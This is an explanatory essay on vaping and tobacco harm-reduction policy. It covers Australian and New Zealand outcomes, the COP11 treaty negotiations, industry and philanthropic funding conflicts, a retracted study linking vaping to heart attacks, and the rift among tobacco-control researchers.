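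The law has not made vapes hard to get. Clearing the Air reports that the government's commissioner for illicit tobacco and e-cigarettes estimated that 95.7 percent of vapes sold in Australia were illegal. The commissioner also estimated that half of all tobacco sold in 2024–25 was illicit. Pharmacy rules can't be the main reason for the illicit cigarette trade. A legal pack costs about A$43, of which roughly A$31 is tobacco tax, and Chapman puts the price of an illegal pack at A$10 to A$15.

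In September 2026, the majority on an Australian Senate committee recommended freezing tobacco tax and adopting vape rules like those New Zealand introduced in 2020. Labor and Greens senators dissented. The public seems to agree with the dissenters about vapes, since 75.1 percent of respondents to the 2025 survey supported pharmacy-only supply.

New Zealand's 2020 law let shops sell regulated nicotine vapes to adults, and the government encouraged smokers to switch. About 12 percent of adults smoked daily just before the law. The rate fell to about 7 percent by 2022–23 and has stayed there. Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* gives the latest figure as 6.8 percent, down from 16.4 percent a little over a decade earlier. But daily vaping among 14- and 15-year-olds rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2022, and was still close to 9 percent in 2024.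 Researchers have measured New Zealand's illicit tobacco trade less often than Australia's, but their estimates put it far below half of the country's tobacco market.

Australia and New Zealand now have similar smoking rates. Chapman finds that 7.8 percent of Australians and 8.3 percent of New Zealanders smoke with any regularity, while 6.0 percent of Australians and 13.8 percent of New Zealanders vape that often. An opponent of vapes would conclude that New Zealand has twice as much vaping and no less smoking. A supporter would reply that New Zealand's smoking rate fell by more than two fifths within about three years of the law, and that legal vapes have spared it most of the black market that Australia has.

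Neither side can prove its case from two countries. Smoking was falling in both before their main laws, and both taxed cigarettes very heavily. They differ in the price of illegal cigarettes, the health of their poorest communities, how they police their borders and how they conduct their surveys, and any of these differences could account for a gap of half a percentage point. Australia is also an imperfect test of restriction because its smokers could buy illegal vapes almost anywhere. Some of those who quit may well have used them, which would support the case for switching to vapes but not the case for the law.

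### Harm reduction in the treaty

Supporters of switching often point out that Article 1(d) of the tobacco treaty counts harm reduction as part of tobacco control, alongside measures on supply and demand. All three are meant to make people healthier "by eliminating or reducing their consumption of tobacco products and exposure to tobacco smoke". GSTHR calls harm reduction one of the treaty's three strategic pillars and accuses the treaty's officials of ignoring it.

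The definition of tobacco control fits vapes quite well. A smoker who switches to vaping consumes less tobacco and produces less smoke, so a policy that encourages switching could count. The definition fits snus and heated tobacco less well because both are still tobacco products. But a definition doesn't oblige governments to do anything, and no later article requires them to offer smokers a safer product. Article 5.2(b), by contrast, requires measures against nicotine addiction.

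By contrast, the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (GATC, 2025), an international network of campaign groups, urged governments to understand harm reduction in the definition as carrying out the measures already in the treaty, such as taxes and smoke-free laws. But then the phrase "harm reduction" adds almost nothing, since those measures already come under supply and demand. GSTHR's reading gives the phrase too much weight, letting part of a definition override an explicit duty. The treaty leaves governments free to permit or ban vapes. The parties acknowledged this in 2014 and 2016, when they invited each other to consider "prohibiting or otherwise regulating" e-cigarettes, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat.

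### The Geneva conference

The parties held their eleventh conference, COP11, in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. Several governments had asked to discuss nicotine addiction and the industry's use of harm reduction. The organisers combined their requests into agenda item 4.5, whose title referred to "the tobacco industry's narrative on 'harm reduction'". Supporters of switching objected that the title settled the question in advance.

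The committee did not reach the item until Friday 21 November, the day before the conference closed (WHO FCTC, *Journal No. 6*, 2025). It then had two rival drafts to consider.

Brazil, the Maldives, Panama and Thailand put forward the stricter proposal. The European Union's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction*, a draft negotiating paper, quotes parts of it. Under the proposal, governments would carry out Article 5.2(b) through measures "such as prohibiting or restricting" the manufacture, sale and use of all new nicotine products, and would "firmly reject" the industry's harm reduction narratives. The EU's draft amendments would have softened this considerably. The measures "could include" prohibition, and governments would consider extending tobacco rules to vapes instead of ensuring that they did so.

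Brazil is a major tobacco grower. An industry union lobbied Brazilian officials on behalf of 138,000 farmers, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, and politicians from tobacco regions followed the country's delegation to Geneva.

Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people, proposed a working group on harm reduction. Nation.Africa's *The bold dare by Saint Kitts and Nevis at COP11*, a strongly favourable article, reports that the group would be open to every party. The group would review the evidence on nicotine and on harm reduction for HIV, drugs and alcohol, agree on terms that distinguish public health measures from industry claims, and report to the next conference in 2027. GATC gave the delegation its "Dirty Ashtray" award, which is meant to shame governments that hold back tobacco control. Industry-funded groups had promoted the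 same idea for months. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but a review of evidence is a modest request.

Filter lists Albania, Gambia, Mozambique, North Macedonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis among the countries that resisted the stricter approach. The Vaping Post, a pro-vaping site, adds New Zealand and Serbia. These lists probably exaggerate support for vapes. The debates were closed to the public, and some of the countries apparently asked only for clearer definitions or for rules based on evidence.

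The parties could not agree on either draft. They put off item 4.5, and another item on the contents of tobacco products, until they meet in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027. The Council of the EU reported that they did adopt decisions on the industry's legal liability, environmental damage and money for tobacco control. They also agreed to press for a ban on the sale and use of tobacco and new nicotine products at all United Nations premises.

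Another decision, the WHO FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), concerned measures that go beyond the treaty, such as banning tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain year. It invites governments "to note" sixteen such measures that experts had listed and calls them voluntary, so it changes no country's law.

The abstinence camp welcomed the decisions but regretted the delay, while supporters of switching were mostly relieved. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *Parties at COP11 Make Important Progress, But Tobacco Industry Interferes* (2025), said that the "vast majority" of parties had supported strong rules for new products, and blamed the delay on "a small but vocal group" repeating industry arguments. Clive Bates, the former director of ASH, told Filter that delegates had "fought themselves to a standstill", and that the conference was a success only compared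 with the damage it might have done. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, quotes the treaty's acting head, Andrew Black, who said only that after many hours of debate "consensus this year just wasn't possible".

GATC also gave New Zealand a Dirty Ashtray, citing its "alarming vaping rates", and gave Mexico, which has banned vapes, an award for its attack on the industry. According to Filter, 14.7 percent of Mexicans smoke, a far higher rate than New Zealand's. The awards make sense if the aim is to keep out new nicotine products and the companies that sell them, but they are hard to defend as a judgement on which country has done more to reduce smoking.

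### Poorer countries

About four in five of the world's smokers live in low- and middle-income countries. If the same is true of all 1.2 billion tobacco users, about 960 million of them live there. WHO estimates that only 86 million adults vape, most of them in rich countries, according to Drink and Drugs News' *One in five adults ‘still addicted to tobacco’, says WHO*. Most of the people whose lives might be saved by switching therefore live in countries where few people have switched. Most of the teenagers who might take up vaping if companies expand there live in these countries too.

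The argument for a ban in poorer countries is partly practical. To run a legal market, a government has to test liquids, license shops, check customers' ages and watch online sellers. Many governments can't yet stop street vendors from selling single cigarettes to children. A ban is simpler to enforce, because customs officers and police can seize any vape they find. The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease made this case in 2020 and urged these countries to prohibit sales.

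Opponents of bans reply that a state too weak to inspect shops can't keep vapes out of them either. Even in Australia, a rich island with well-funded customs officers, nearly all vapes are sold illegally. Illegal sellers pay no tax and have no reason to turn away children, while cigarettes stay on sale everywhere. A government that permits vapes could tax them to pay for inspectors, though it would have to collect that tax from thousands of small traders.

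A ban on e-cigarettes probably works best where hardly anyone vapes yet, as in India in 2019, and worst where sellers already have a large market. Smokers also lose less from a ban where they couldn't afford to switch to vaping anyway, and in poorer countries a disposable vape typically costs far more than a pack of cheap cigarettes. A government with few inspectors may do better to raise cigarette taxes first, because it can collect most of the money from a handful of factories and importers.

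Some governments also have money at stake. GSTHR lists China, Thailand, Vietnam, Egypt and Iran among the states with large holdings in tobacco companies, and China's state tobacco company alone sells 46 percent of the world's cigarettes. Thailand, which co-sponsored the strict draft in Geneva, would lose revenue if its smokers switched to vapes, though its health officials may also sincerely want to protect children.

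## Funding, conflicts of interest and credibility

When the Geneva talks stalled, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids blamed countries that had repeated the tobacco industry's arguments. Under the tobacco treaty, this is a serious charge even if the arguments are sound. Article 5.3 protects tobacco policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", and it can give officials legal grounds to exclude someone from a meeting without deciding whether that person is right.

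### Article 5.3 and who may speak

In November 2008, the treaty's parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which spell out what the article requires. The guidelines quote a finding, based on tobacco companies' internal documents, that the industry had long tried to undermine efforts by governments and WHO to combat smoking. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* summarises the principle behind the guidelines as a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only as far as they must to regulate them, and do so openly.

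Article 5.3 was a sensible rule for cigarettes, because health officials could learn how to reduce smoking without help from the companies that profited from it. Vapes make the rule harder to apply. Scientists who take no money from Philip Morris may still agree with it that smokers should switch. Under Article 5.3, these scientists don't count as part of the industry, and research isn't presumed false because a tobacco company paid for it. But the rule makes accusations of industry ties very useful, because a campaigner who can prove one may get an opponent excluded without having to answer the opponent's argument.

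The treaty has no rule like Article 5.3 for other sources of money, such as drug companies that sell nicotine patches and gum, or wealthy donors with strong views on vaping.

### Philip Morris and its foundation

On 13 September 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, announced that it would support a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. According to WHO (2017), the company expected to give about $80 million a year for 12 years, or about $960 million in total. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had worked at WHO while governments negotiated the tobacco control treaty.

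The treaty's officials objected within a week. Their statement, *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Secretariat's statement* (2017), called the foundation "a clear attempt to breach the WHO FCTC" and pointed out that the treaty "had no single architect". On 28 September, WHO said it would not work with the foundation and governments should not either. Yach rebuked WHO and insisted his work was independent, according to Medical Dialogues' *WHO tells governments to reject Philip Morris-funded smoking foundation*. The Wire's *Why a Philip Morris-Funded Foundation Is Repeatedly Denounced by WHO* reports that he was still writing to senior WHO officials that December to propose a partnership. More than 100 organisations later urged WHO's executive board to turn him down.

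WHO's refusal did not depend on the quality of the foundation's research, because a cigarette company that pays for anti-smoking research gains respectability even if every study is honest. Philip Morris was still selling cigarettes. The yearly payments were also a problem, since researchers who expect their next grant to come from one company can guess which findings would put that grant at risk without being told.

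That arrangement ended in September 2023, when the two sides signed a final grant agreement. Philip Morris made a last payment of $140 million, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts* (2024), and in May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. Its new head, Cliff Douglas, said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", as Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024) reported. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees* reports that the group put most of its remaining money into corporate bonds and US government debt.

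WHO kept its position after the foundation changed its name. WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) said that the renamed group still relied on Philip Morris's money and served the industry's strategy. Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) made the same complaint and noted the chief executive's sudden departure.

The 2023 agreement removed one kind of influence, since Philip Morris can no longer reward or punish the group with the next payment. But the company set the group up, and the money still came from selling cigarettes. The agreement gives people who worry mainly about biased findings less reason for concern, but it makes no difference to those who think no health body should take tobacco money.

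### JUUL's research

In 2021, while the FDA was deciding whether JUUL's products could stay on the market, the *American Journal of Health Behavior* devoted a special issue to 11 studies that JUUL had funded. The company paid the journal $51,000, which also made the articles free to read.

Readers knew who had paid for those articles and could allow for it, but it is harder to allow for results that researchers leave out. *New image, same tactics*, a paper on how the industry promotes vaping, cites an independent check of clinical trials sponsored by JUUL, which found that the researchers had reported or properly accounted for only 46 percent of the outcomes they had said in advance they would measure. If researchers measure ten things and publish only the five that came out well, each number may be correct and the overall impression still wrong. A second review found that JUUL's research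 programme failed seven of eight criteria for industry-supported science.

### Bloomberg's money

The biggest private donor to tobacco control is Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York. Bloomberg Philanthropies (2025) puts his spending at $1.6 billion since 2005, an average of about $80 million a year, which is the same as Philip Morris promised Yach. Much of Bloomberg's money has paid for work that both camps support, such as campaigns for cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws in poorer countries.

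Bloomberg has also paid for campaigns against vapes. Bloomberg Philanthropies (2019) announced a $160 million programme on 10 September 2019, during the lung injury outbreak. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids led it, and its goals included a ban on all flavoured e-cigarettes. The first target was bans in at least 20 cities and states (Wang, 2019, *Bloomberg Takes on Vaping After Giving $1 Billion to Fight Tobacco*). By 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies credited the effort with 55 state and local bans and set aside another $140 million to reduce teenage vaping in America. The two sums are a little under a fifth of Bloomberg's total spending on tobacco.

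A person with no commercial interest in whether vaping is safer than smoking can still be badly wrong about it. Michael Bloomberg, who had no such interest, said "Vaping is as bad, if not worse, than smoking" at the launch of his campaign against youth vaping, according to WABC's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $160 million to stop kids from vaping, using e-cigarettes* (2019). Tests of toxicants in vapers' bodies had already given good reason to think otherwise.

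Bloomberg funds many of the organisations that speak for the abstinence camp. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the first five organisations to carry out his tobacco programme included the Campaign itself, WHO and the World Lung Foundation, now called Vital Strategies. Bloomberg is also a WHO Global Ambassador, and the World Lung Foundation publicised the appeal to WHO's board against Yach. He also funds many of the people who track the tobacco industry's money, including the watchdog behind Expose Tobacco, whose partners include the University of Bath researchers who run TobaccoTactics.

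Bloomberg's funding is not secret, and it creates a different kind of conflict from Philip Morris's. A cigarette company can profit directly from a finding that its newer products are safe, while Bloomberg earns nothing when a city bans mango-flavoured pods. The pressures on recipients are more similar. A charity with tens of millions of dollars to campaign against flavours would find it very awkward to announce that flavours help smokers quit.

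Critics object most to this funding in poorer countries, where a modest grant buys more. *Bloomberg Commits Another $420 Million to Tobacco Control*, an article on the pro-vaping site Vaping360, says the money "buys prohibition" there. Critics' main example is the Philippines, where members of the House of Representatives in 2021 questioned the country's Food and Drug Administration about grants from the Bloomberg programme and the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease. The agency was then drafting rules for vapes, which the Union had urged poorer countries to ban. Officials acknowledged the grants but denied that the money had influenced the rules. Bloomberg Philanthropies openly lists legal support, research and training among the things it pays for.

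A regulator writing the rules for a product should not take money from a group that wants the product banned, or from its manufacturer. A short-staffed regulator that accepts help from a health charity is not taking a bribe, but the legislators were right to ask about the money. Their country also has powerful tobacco interests, however, and in 2022 a new law moved most regulation of vapes to the trade department and lowered the buying age from 21 to 18, over the objections of health officials.

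### Whether money changes findings

Several teams have compared what researchers conclude with who paid them. The largest comparison is by Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*. They collected 826 journal articles from 1992 to 2016 on replacing cigarettes with products such as vapes and snus, and judged whether each article was for or against the idea:

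| Funding or ties disclosed | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette companies (57 articles) | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| Tobacco companies (59) | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| Drug companies (124) | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| None of these | 41% | 10% | 49% |

Of all the articles, 49 percent were in favour and 42 percent against. Among those without industry funding, slightly more were against than in favour. Counting all the articles would therefore have given a misleading idea of what independent researchers thought.

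The table can't show why the pattern exists. Companies may change the views of the people they pay, or they may pay people who already agree with them. The figures for drug companies suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the pattern. Articles with drug-company funding mostly favoured vaping, even though vapes compete with nicotine patches and gum, and some supporters of vaping suspect that drug companies pay for hostility to it. Drug companies tend to fund researchers who treat smokers, and those researchers may welcome another way to help their patients.

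Martínez, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, found something similar in 404 publications published up to August 2014. Those with a disclosed company tie were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions. When the researchers looked at each industry separately, only ties to drug companies were clearly associated with such conclusions, though just 12 publications had ties to tobacco companies, too few to reveal much. More than a third of the publications had no disclosure statement. In another 18, the authors said they had no conflict and then acknowledged support from a company.

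Nationality complicates the comparison, because Hendlin and colleagues classed 65 percent of British articles as favourable and 35 percent of American ones. British researchers worked with health officials who had long accepted nicotine as a treatment, which may explain much of the gap. Money may also explain some of it, since Martínez and colleagues found ties to e-cigarette companies in 23 percent of European publications and 2 percent of North American ones.

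Most of the articles in the larger study were also opinion pieces, reviews and letters, so it measures what people advocate more than what they find. *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019) comes closer to measuring findings. Two assessors read the abstracts of 94 laboratory studies of vapour, liquids and their effects on cells, without knowing who had written them. Of the studies without a financial conflict, 95 percent found potential harm, compared with 39 percent of those with one and 8 percent of those linked to tobacco companies. The last figure appears to be one study out of 13.

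That gap is too large to ignore, but it takes little for a finding to count as "potential harm". A chemist who detects formaldehyde in vapour at a hundredth of its level in smoke has found a potentially harmful substance. Another who reports the same measurement but stresses the comparison with smoking may seem to have found none. Both reports could be accurate, and a smoker deciding whether to switch needs the comparison more than the fact that formaldehyde was detected.

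Funding seems to matter much less in trials of vapes for quitting smoking. Cochrane's conclusions stayed the same without the industry-supported trials. In the 2025 edition, only one of the nine trials comparing nicotine vapes with nicotine replacement had industry funding, and when Lindson and colleagues removed it, the ratio favouring vapes rose slightly, from 1.55 to 1.60. Trials leave less room for interpretation than opinion pieces because researchers have to count how many people stopped smoking.

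Money also affects which studies people cite. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* examined submissions to a New Zealand consultation on vaping rules and found that health bodies cited more independent research, while companies cited more research funded by the tobacco industry. But organisations also used the same studies to support opposite policies, so better disclosure would not have ended the argument.

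A funding tie is a good reason to look for particular faults, such as missing outcomes, a flattering comparison or data that nobody else can check, but it doesn't show that the faults are there. The same is true of ties that don't involve company money. Hendlin and colleagues worked at Stanton Glantz's research centre in San Francisco and thanked him for advice on their analysis. They correctly declared no financial conflicts, but they were not neutral about e-cigarettes. They said the 95 percent estimate had tobacco and e-cigarette funding, although its sponsor had told the panel that it took no money from either industry. Their counts could still be right, and other researchers can check them against the published list of articles.

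### The heart attack paper

In June 2019 Glantz and Dharma Bhatta published a paper on vaping and heart attacks in the *Journal of the American Heart Association*. They used a large US government survey from 2013 and 2014 that asked adults whether they vaped and whether they had ever had a heart attack. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that daily vapers had 2.25 times the odds of having had a heart attack, and occasional vapers 1.99 times. According to Dobkowski (2019), in *Paper on e-cigarette use and MI risk retracted*, they concluded that doctors should not recommend vapes to people who have had a heart attack or are at risk of one. Glantz (2019) went further on his university's website, claiming that vaping causes heart attacks, in *More evidence that e-cigs cause heart attacks, this time from PATH*.

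The result was based on 38 vapers who had had heart attacks. Brad Rodu and Nantaporn Plurphanswat, of the University of Louisville, obtained the same data. In a letter to the journal that July, they reported that most of the 38 had their heart attack before they started vaping, on average by almost a decade (Rodu and Plurphanswat, 2019).

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 500 people out of 10,000 have had a heart attack, all before vapes existed. Later 20 percent of them take up vaping, perhaps because a doctor has told them to stop smoking, but only 10 percent of everyone else does:

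| | Had a heart attack | Had none |
|---|---|---|
| Vape | 100 | 950 |
| Don't vape | 400 | 8,550 |

The vapers' odds of having had a heart attack, compared with everyone else's, are

(100 ÷ 950) ÷ (400 ÷ 8,550) = 2.25

This is the figure that Bhatta and Glantz found for daily vapers, in a world where vaping has caused no heart attacks at all.

A reviewer had raised the problem before publication. Bhatta and Glantz responded with an extra analysis of people whose first heart attack came in or after 2007, when vapes first went on sale in America. The estimates stayed about the same but were no longer statistically significant. This did not solve the problem, because someone could have had a heart attack in 2008 and started vaping in 2012. They also checked whether people with a past heart attack were more likely to be vaping in the survey's next round, and found no sign of it. That is some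 evidence against the explanation in the example, but a heart attack that happened before someone vaped is still not evidence that vaping caused it.

The editors asked for a new analysis based on when each person had started vaping, but by then the two researchers had lost access to the data. They had published some sample sizes without permission from the University of Michigan, which controls the data, and Michigan had cut off their whole university. Glantz calls this "a blunder on our part" in *Journal of American Heart Association caves to pressure from e-cig interests*. After the researchers missed the deadline, the journal retracted the paper on 18 February 2020 because its editors were concerned that the conclusion was unreliable. The editors did not allege misconduct, and they admitted that nobody at the journal had made sure the researchers did what the reviewer asked.

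Glantz refused to withdraw the paper and still defends it. He argues that retraction is meant for misconduct, and that the journal should have printed the criticism with a reply. It would have been fairer to show him the detailed criticism, which he says the journal never did. But journals also retract honest work when they no longer trust its conclusions, and the editors had given the authors a chance to correct their paper.

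He also argues that including heart attacks from before vapes were on sale would make any effect harder to detect. That is true if having a heart attack doesn't affect who takes up vaping, but if survivors are more likely to switch, the data can show an effect where there is none, as in the example. Finally, he says the paper never claimed that vaping causes heart attacks, although his own announcement of the paper did make that claim.

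Glantz's criticism of the rival analysis is stronger. Rodu and Plurphanswat reclassified vapers who had their heart attack first as people who didn't vape, but still counted the vapers without heart attacks as vapers. In the example, that would move all 100 people from the top row to the bottom one, and vaping would seem to prevent heart attacks completely. With the real data, the reclassification cut occasional vapers' odds of a heart attack to 0.18 times those of people who had never vaped. Glantz points out that such strong protection is biologically implausible. The letter nonetheless presented the result as showing that vapers were much less likely to have had a heart attack.

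A sounder method is to follow people who have never had a heart attack and see who has one later. Bhatta and Glantz also did this and found no significant link with vaping, which Glantz attributes to the small number of cases.

Both sides had ties that readers might want to know about. Since 2005, tobacco companies had given Rodu's university grants to support his work. The 2019 letter didn't mention the grants, though a later one in the journal *Addiction* did. Sixteen other researchers, including Kenneth Warner, Peter Hajek and Ann McNeill, wrote to support the criticism and declared no competing interests. According to Glantz, two of them, David Abrams and Raymond Niaura, sat on an advisory council of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. If so, they should have declared it. But the dates of the heart attacks were in the survey, and they would have been just as damaging to the paper if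 a critic with no such ties had pointed them out. Rodu, who had tobacco funding, found a real flaw in the work of a researcher who had none, but the analysis he then offered was also flawed.

The retraction did not settle whether vaping damages the heart. Using a different national survey, Naqvi and Searles (2025), in *Association between electronic cigarette use and cardiovascular disease*, linked vaping to heart attacks and angina but not to stroke or heart failure. *Questionable Effects of Electronic Cigarette Use on Cardiovascular Diseases* reanalysed data from another study that had linked vaping to heart attacks in people who had never smoked, and found no link with coronary heart disease or stroke.

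Supporters of vaping have had a paper retracted too. Floe Foxon and three colleagues at PinneyAssociates, a consultancy that has worked for JUUL, had modelled how smoking among American adults changed as vaping spread. They assumed that nobody vaped in 2010, which contradicted the available data. The editors of *BMC Public Health* retracted the paper in October 2023 after readers complained, according to *Retraction Note* (Foxon, Selya and colleagues, 2023). Like Glantz, the authors disagreed with the decision.

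## How the movement handled its disagreement

Former allies in the movement were questioning each other's motives long before journals retracted papers on vaping. The quarrel became public in 2014, when the two sides sent opposing letters to Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, a few months before the parties to the tobacco treaty met in Moscow.

### The 2014 letters

On 26 May 2014, 53 researchers and doctors urged Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, to make harm reduction part of WHO's strategy. Their letter, *Reducing the toll of death and disease from tobacco* (Abrams, Axéll and colleagues, 2014), set out ten principles and said that vapes and similar products might save "hundreds of millions of lives". On 16 June, 129 people responded with a letter organised by Stanton Glantz. They supported WHO's cautious approach and opposed exempting vapes from any of the rules in its tobacco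 control treaty.

| | The 53 | The 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Control advertising to young people and non-smokers, but do not ban it all | Apply the treaty's rules |
| Vaping indoors | Let the owner of the building decide | Protect bystanders |
| Quitting | Many smokers will keep smoking unless they have a safer source of nicotine | Smokers who vape are less likely to quit |
| Young people | No credible evidence of a gateway | Vaping is growing fast, even among those who have never smoked |
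| Tobacco companies | Harsh rules on vapes protect cigarettes from competition | WHO must not treat the companies as partners |

Martin McKee, one of the 129, tried to explain in *Electronic cigarettes* (2014) how informed people could disagree so completely. He noted that many of the 53 had worked on addiction and thought first of the individual smoker, while the 129 were mostly public health specialists, paediatricians and heart doctors who worried about the whole population. He added that a few of the 53 had links to the tobacco industry.

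People at the same institution also took opposite sides. Nigel Gray, who had persuaded the government of Victoria to replace tobacco sponsorship, was one of the 53 and an honorary associate of Cancer Council Victoria, whose chief executive signed the reply. Linda Bauld, who directed a social marketing institute at the University of Stirling, signed with Gray, while two of the institute's researchers signed with Glantz.

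Later trials contradicted what the 129 signatories wrote about quitting, and later cohort studies made the gateway hypothesis harder to dismiss as quickly as the 53 did. The letter from the 53 also cited no research, as *Some Comments on the May 26 letter from public health specialists* (Glantz, 2014) soon pointed out.

In October the parties invited governments to consider "prohibiting or regulating" vapes. The parties also asked governments to keep vapes from young people and non-smokers, and referred them to a list of possible measures that included a ban on fruit flavours. In *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties urges regulation, including bans, of e-cigs*, Glantz (2014) presented this as a defeat for "e-cigarette enthusiasts". Philip Morris International was pleased too. In a leaked email from the last day of the meeting, Koddermann (2014) told colleagues that the text "meets the campaign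 objectives", since it did not recommend banning vapes or regulating them like cigarettes.

Glantz and Philip Morris could both claim success because the decision left each government free to do almost anything. The 53 signatories of one letter did not get harm reduction into the text, and the 129 who signed the other did not get a recommendation that every government apply the treaty's rules to e-cigarettes. It is hard to show that either letter changed the result.

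Coral Gartner had signed the first letter, and Ruth Malone, who edited the journal *Tobacco Control*, had signed the reply. That September, the two wrote in *Duelling letters* that they had felt pressed to choose between positions that neither of them entirely agreed with. They thought the tobacco companies must be "pretty pleased", because the fight took attention away from cigarettes and divided the companies' opponents. They believed most people on both sides wanted quality standards for vapes, limits on advertising and no sales to children.

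They were right about sales to children and largely right about advertising, since the 53 had called controls on advertising to young people "certainly justified". They were too hopeful about indoor vaping, saying that including vapes in clean air policies had widespread support when the 53 had specifically rejected it.

Gartner and Malone proposed that anyone who asked for looser rules on vapes should also ask for tighter rules on cigarettes, or for an end to their sale. Britain's 2026 law, which phases out cigarettes but not vapes, comes close to this.

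### Accusations and exclusion

In a June 2015 *BMJ* investigation, *Why e-cigarettes are dividing the public health community*, Gornall (2015) reported that Deborah Arnott, the head of ASH, had shared a conference platform in California with the chief medical officer of British American Tobacco's e-cigarette company. Both had spoken against harsh restrictions. Simon Capewell, one of the 129, said that colleagues who found themselves arguing in the same direction as the industry should pause. Arnott wanted to counter "moralistic dogma", and said some people in public health were "obsessed by e-cigarettes".

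Gornall also reported that Gerry Stimson, an organiser of the first letter, had accepted hospitality from British American Tobacco, and that his company had received funding from its e-cigarette business. Karl Fagerström, another of the 53 signatories, had written a paper that the same business paid for. Readers of the letter deserved to know this, but it didn't show that the other 51 were working for the industry. John Britton, who also signed, complained that opponents treated anyone who defended vapes as "either an idiot or a tobacco industry poodle". But Britton was wary of the industry himself, and feared that cigarette companies were buying vape firms "to have them fail".

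People who criticised vapes were abused and threatened online, as well as insulted by colleagues. After McKee wrote a sceptical article in 2013, he received hundreds of messages on Twitter, nearly all of them abusive. Someone later sent a picture of a noose, captioned "Your days are numbered", to two of a group of four critics that included McKee and Glantz. McKee complained that health professionals who supported vapes had not condemned the attacks, and that some had joined in by calling cautious colleagues criminals.

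Supporters of switching smokers to e-cigarettes complain mostly about being excluded. K. Michael Cummings told NPR that funding for harm reduction research can be hard to get, and he called this censorship. Yach said he had been "excommunicated". Filter's *Can the US Tobacco Control Debate Ever Find Common Ground?* reports that the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco bars industry employees from its meetings. It also reports that Kenneth Warner, Cliff Douglas and other experts tried for months to meet Michael Bloomberg about flavoured vapes, but he would not see them.

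These complaints differ in strength. A scientific society has good reason to keep tobacco company staff out after what the companies did with light cigarettes, even if it loses some useful knowledge. It is much harder to defend shunning someone like Cummings, who has spent his career testifying against those companies. But "censorship" overstates what happened to his side as a whole, because fifteen past presidents of the same society put their case in a leading American journal. To test the claim about funding, someone would have to compare how often grant panels reject similar proposals from each camp.

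The hostility also affected people who had taken no side. An official in Scotland's health service told Smith and colleagues about being reluctant to ask academics for advice, because consulting one looked like joining that person's camp.

### Why more evidence did not bring agreement

Smith and colleagues interviewed their 26 people mostly in 2016 and 2017, and went back to 11 of the organisations in 2019 and 2020. They found four positions where others had seen two camps:

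| Main concern | Rules wanted for vapes | Could evidence change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping smokers switch | Light | Unlikely; many who held this view had money in vapes |
| Vapes might lead young people to smoke or make smoking seem normal again | Moderate | Yes |
| Tobacco companies might regain influence over policy | Fairly strict | To some extent |
| Nicotine addiction is wrong in itself | Much like those for tobacco | No |

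Someone who objects to addiction in itself and someone who puts smokers' health first will still disagree after reading the same trial. But few interviewees objected to addiction in itself. Most had one or both of the middle two concerns. One health organisation dropped its call for very strong rules after several years of figures showed no sign of a gateway in Britain.

In their submissions, groups used the same body of research to support opposite policies. Children in Scotland, a charity, wanted restrictions on indoor vaping because vapour from some devices contained more of certain metals than smoke did. Cancer Research UK opposed a ban because vapour usually contained far lower levels of toxicants than smoke, a claim compatible with the first. Totally Wicked, a vape company, went further and cited a study as proof that advertising had no correlation with children's vaping, though the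 study had not measured this.

Interviewees also judged research partly by whether they trusted the researcher. As old friendships broke down, a new study from the other camp became less likely to persuade anyone.

By 2019 and 2020 the argument had calmed down, but mainly because Britain had settled its rules and health bodies were busy with Brexit. None of the people interviewed a second time mentioned an important new study, although the large English trial of vapes against nicotine replacement had come out early in 2019. Perhaps they hadn't heard of it, or perhaps it didn't address their worries, since a trial of quitting among adults provides no evidence about children or the influence of tobacco companies.

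Smith and colleagues were more hopeful than earlier researchers that evidence could settle the matter, because so many people said they were undecided. But one interviewee cautioned that people in a bitter argument gain by presenting themselves as moderate.

### Attempts to mend the split

In January 2022, Micah Berman, Pamela Ling, Joanna Cohen and others wrote an unusually friendly reply to the fifteen past presidents, who had argued in 2021 that American policy neglected adult smokers. They asked colleagues to stop sorting scientists into "opponents" and "supporters" of e-cigarettes. Filter's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of Common Ground in US Tobacco Control?* reports their view that most scientists would accept vapes for adults who want to switch, and would want young people to avoid nicotine. This was a concession from Ling, who had been one of the 129 in 2014.

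The letter also warned against presenting harm reduction as "the only solution". The past presidents wanted higher cigarette taxes as well, so the letter, though an attempt to make peace, described their position as more extreme than it was.

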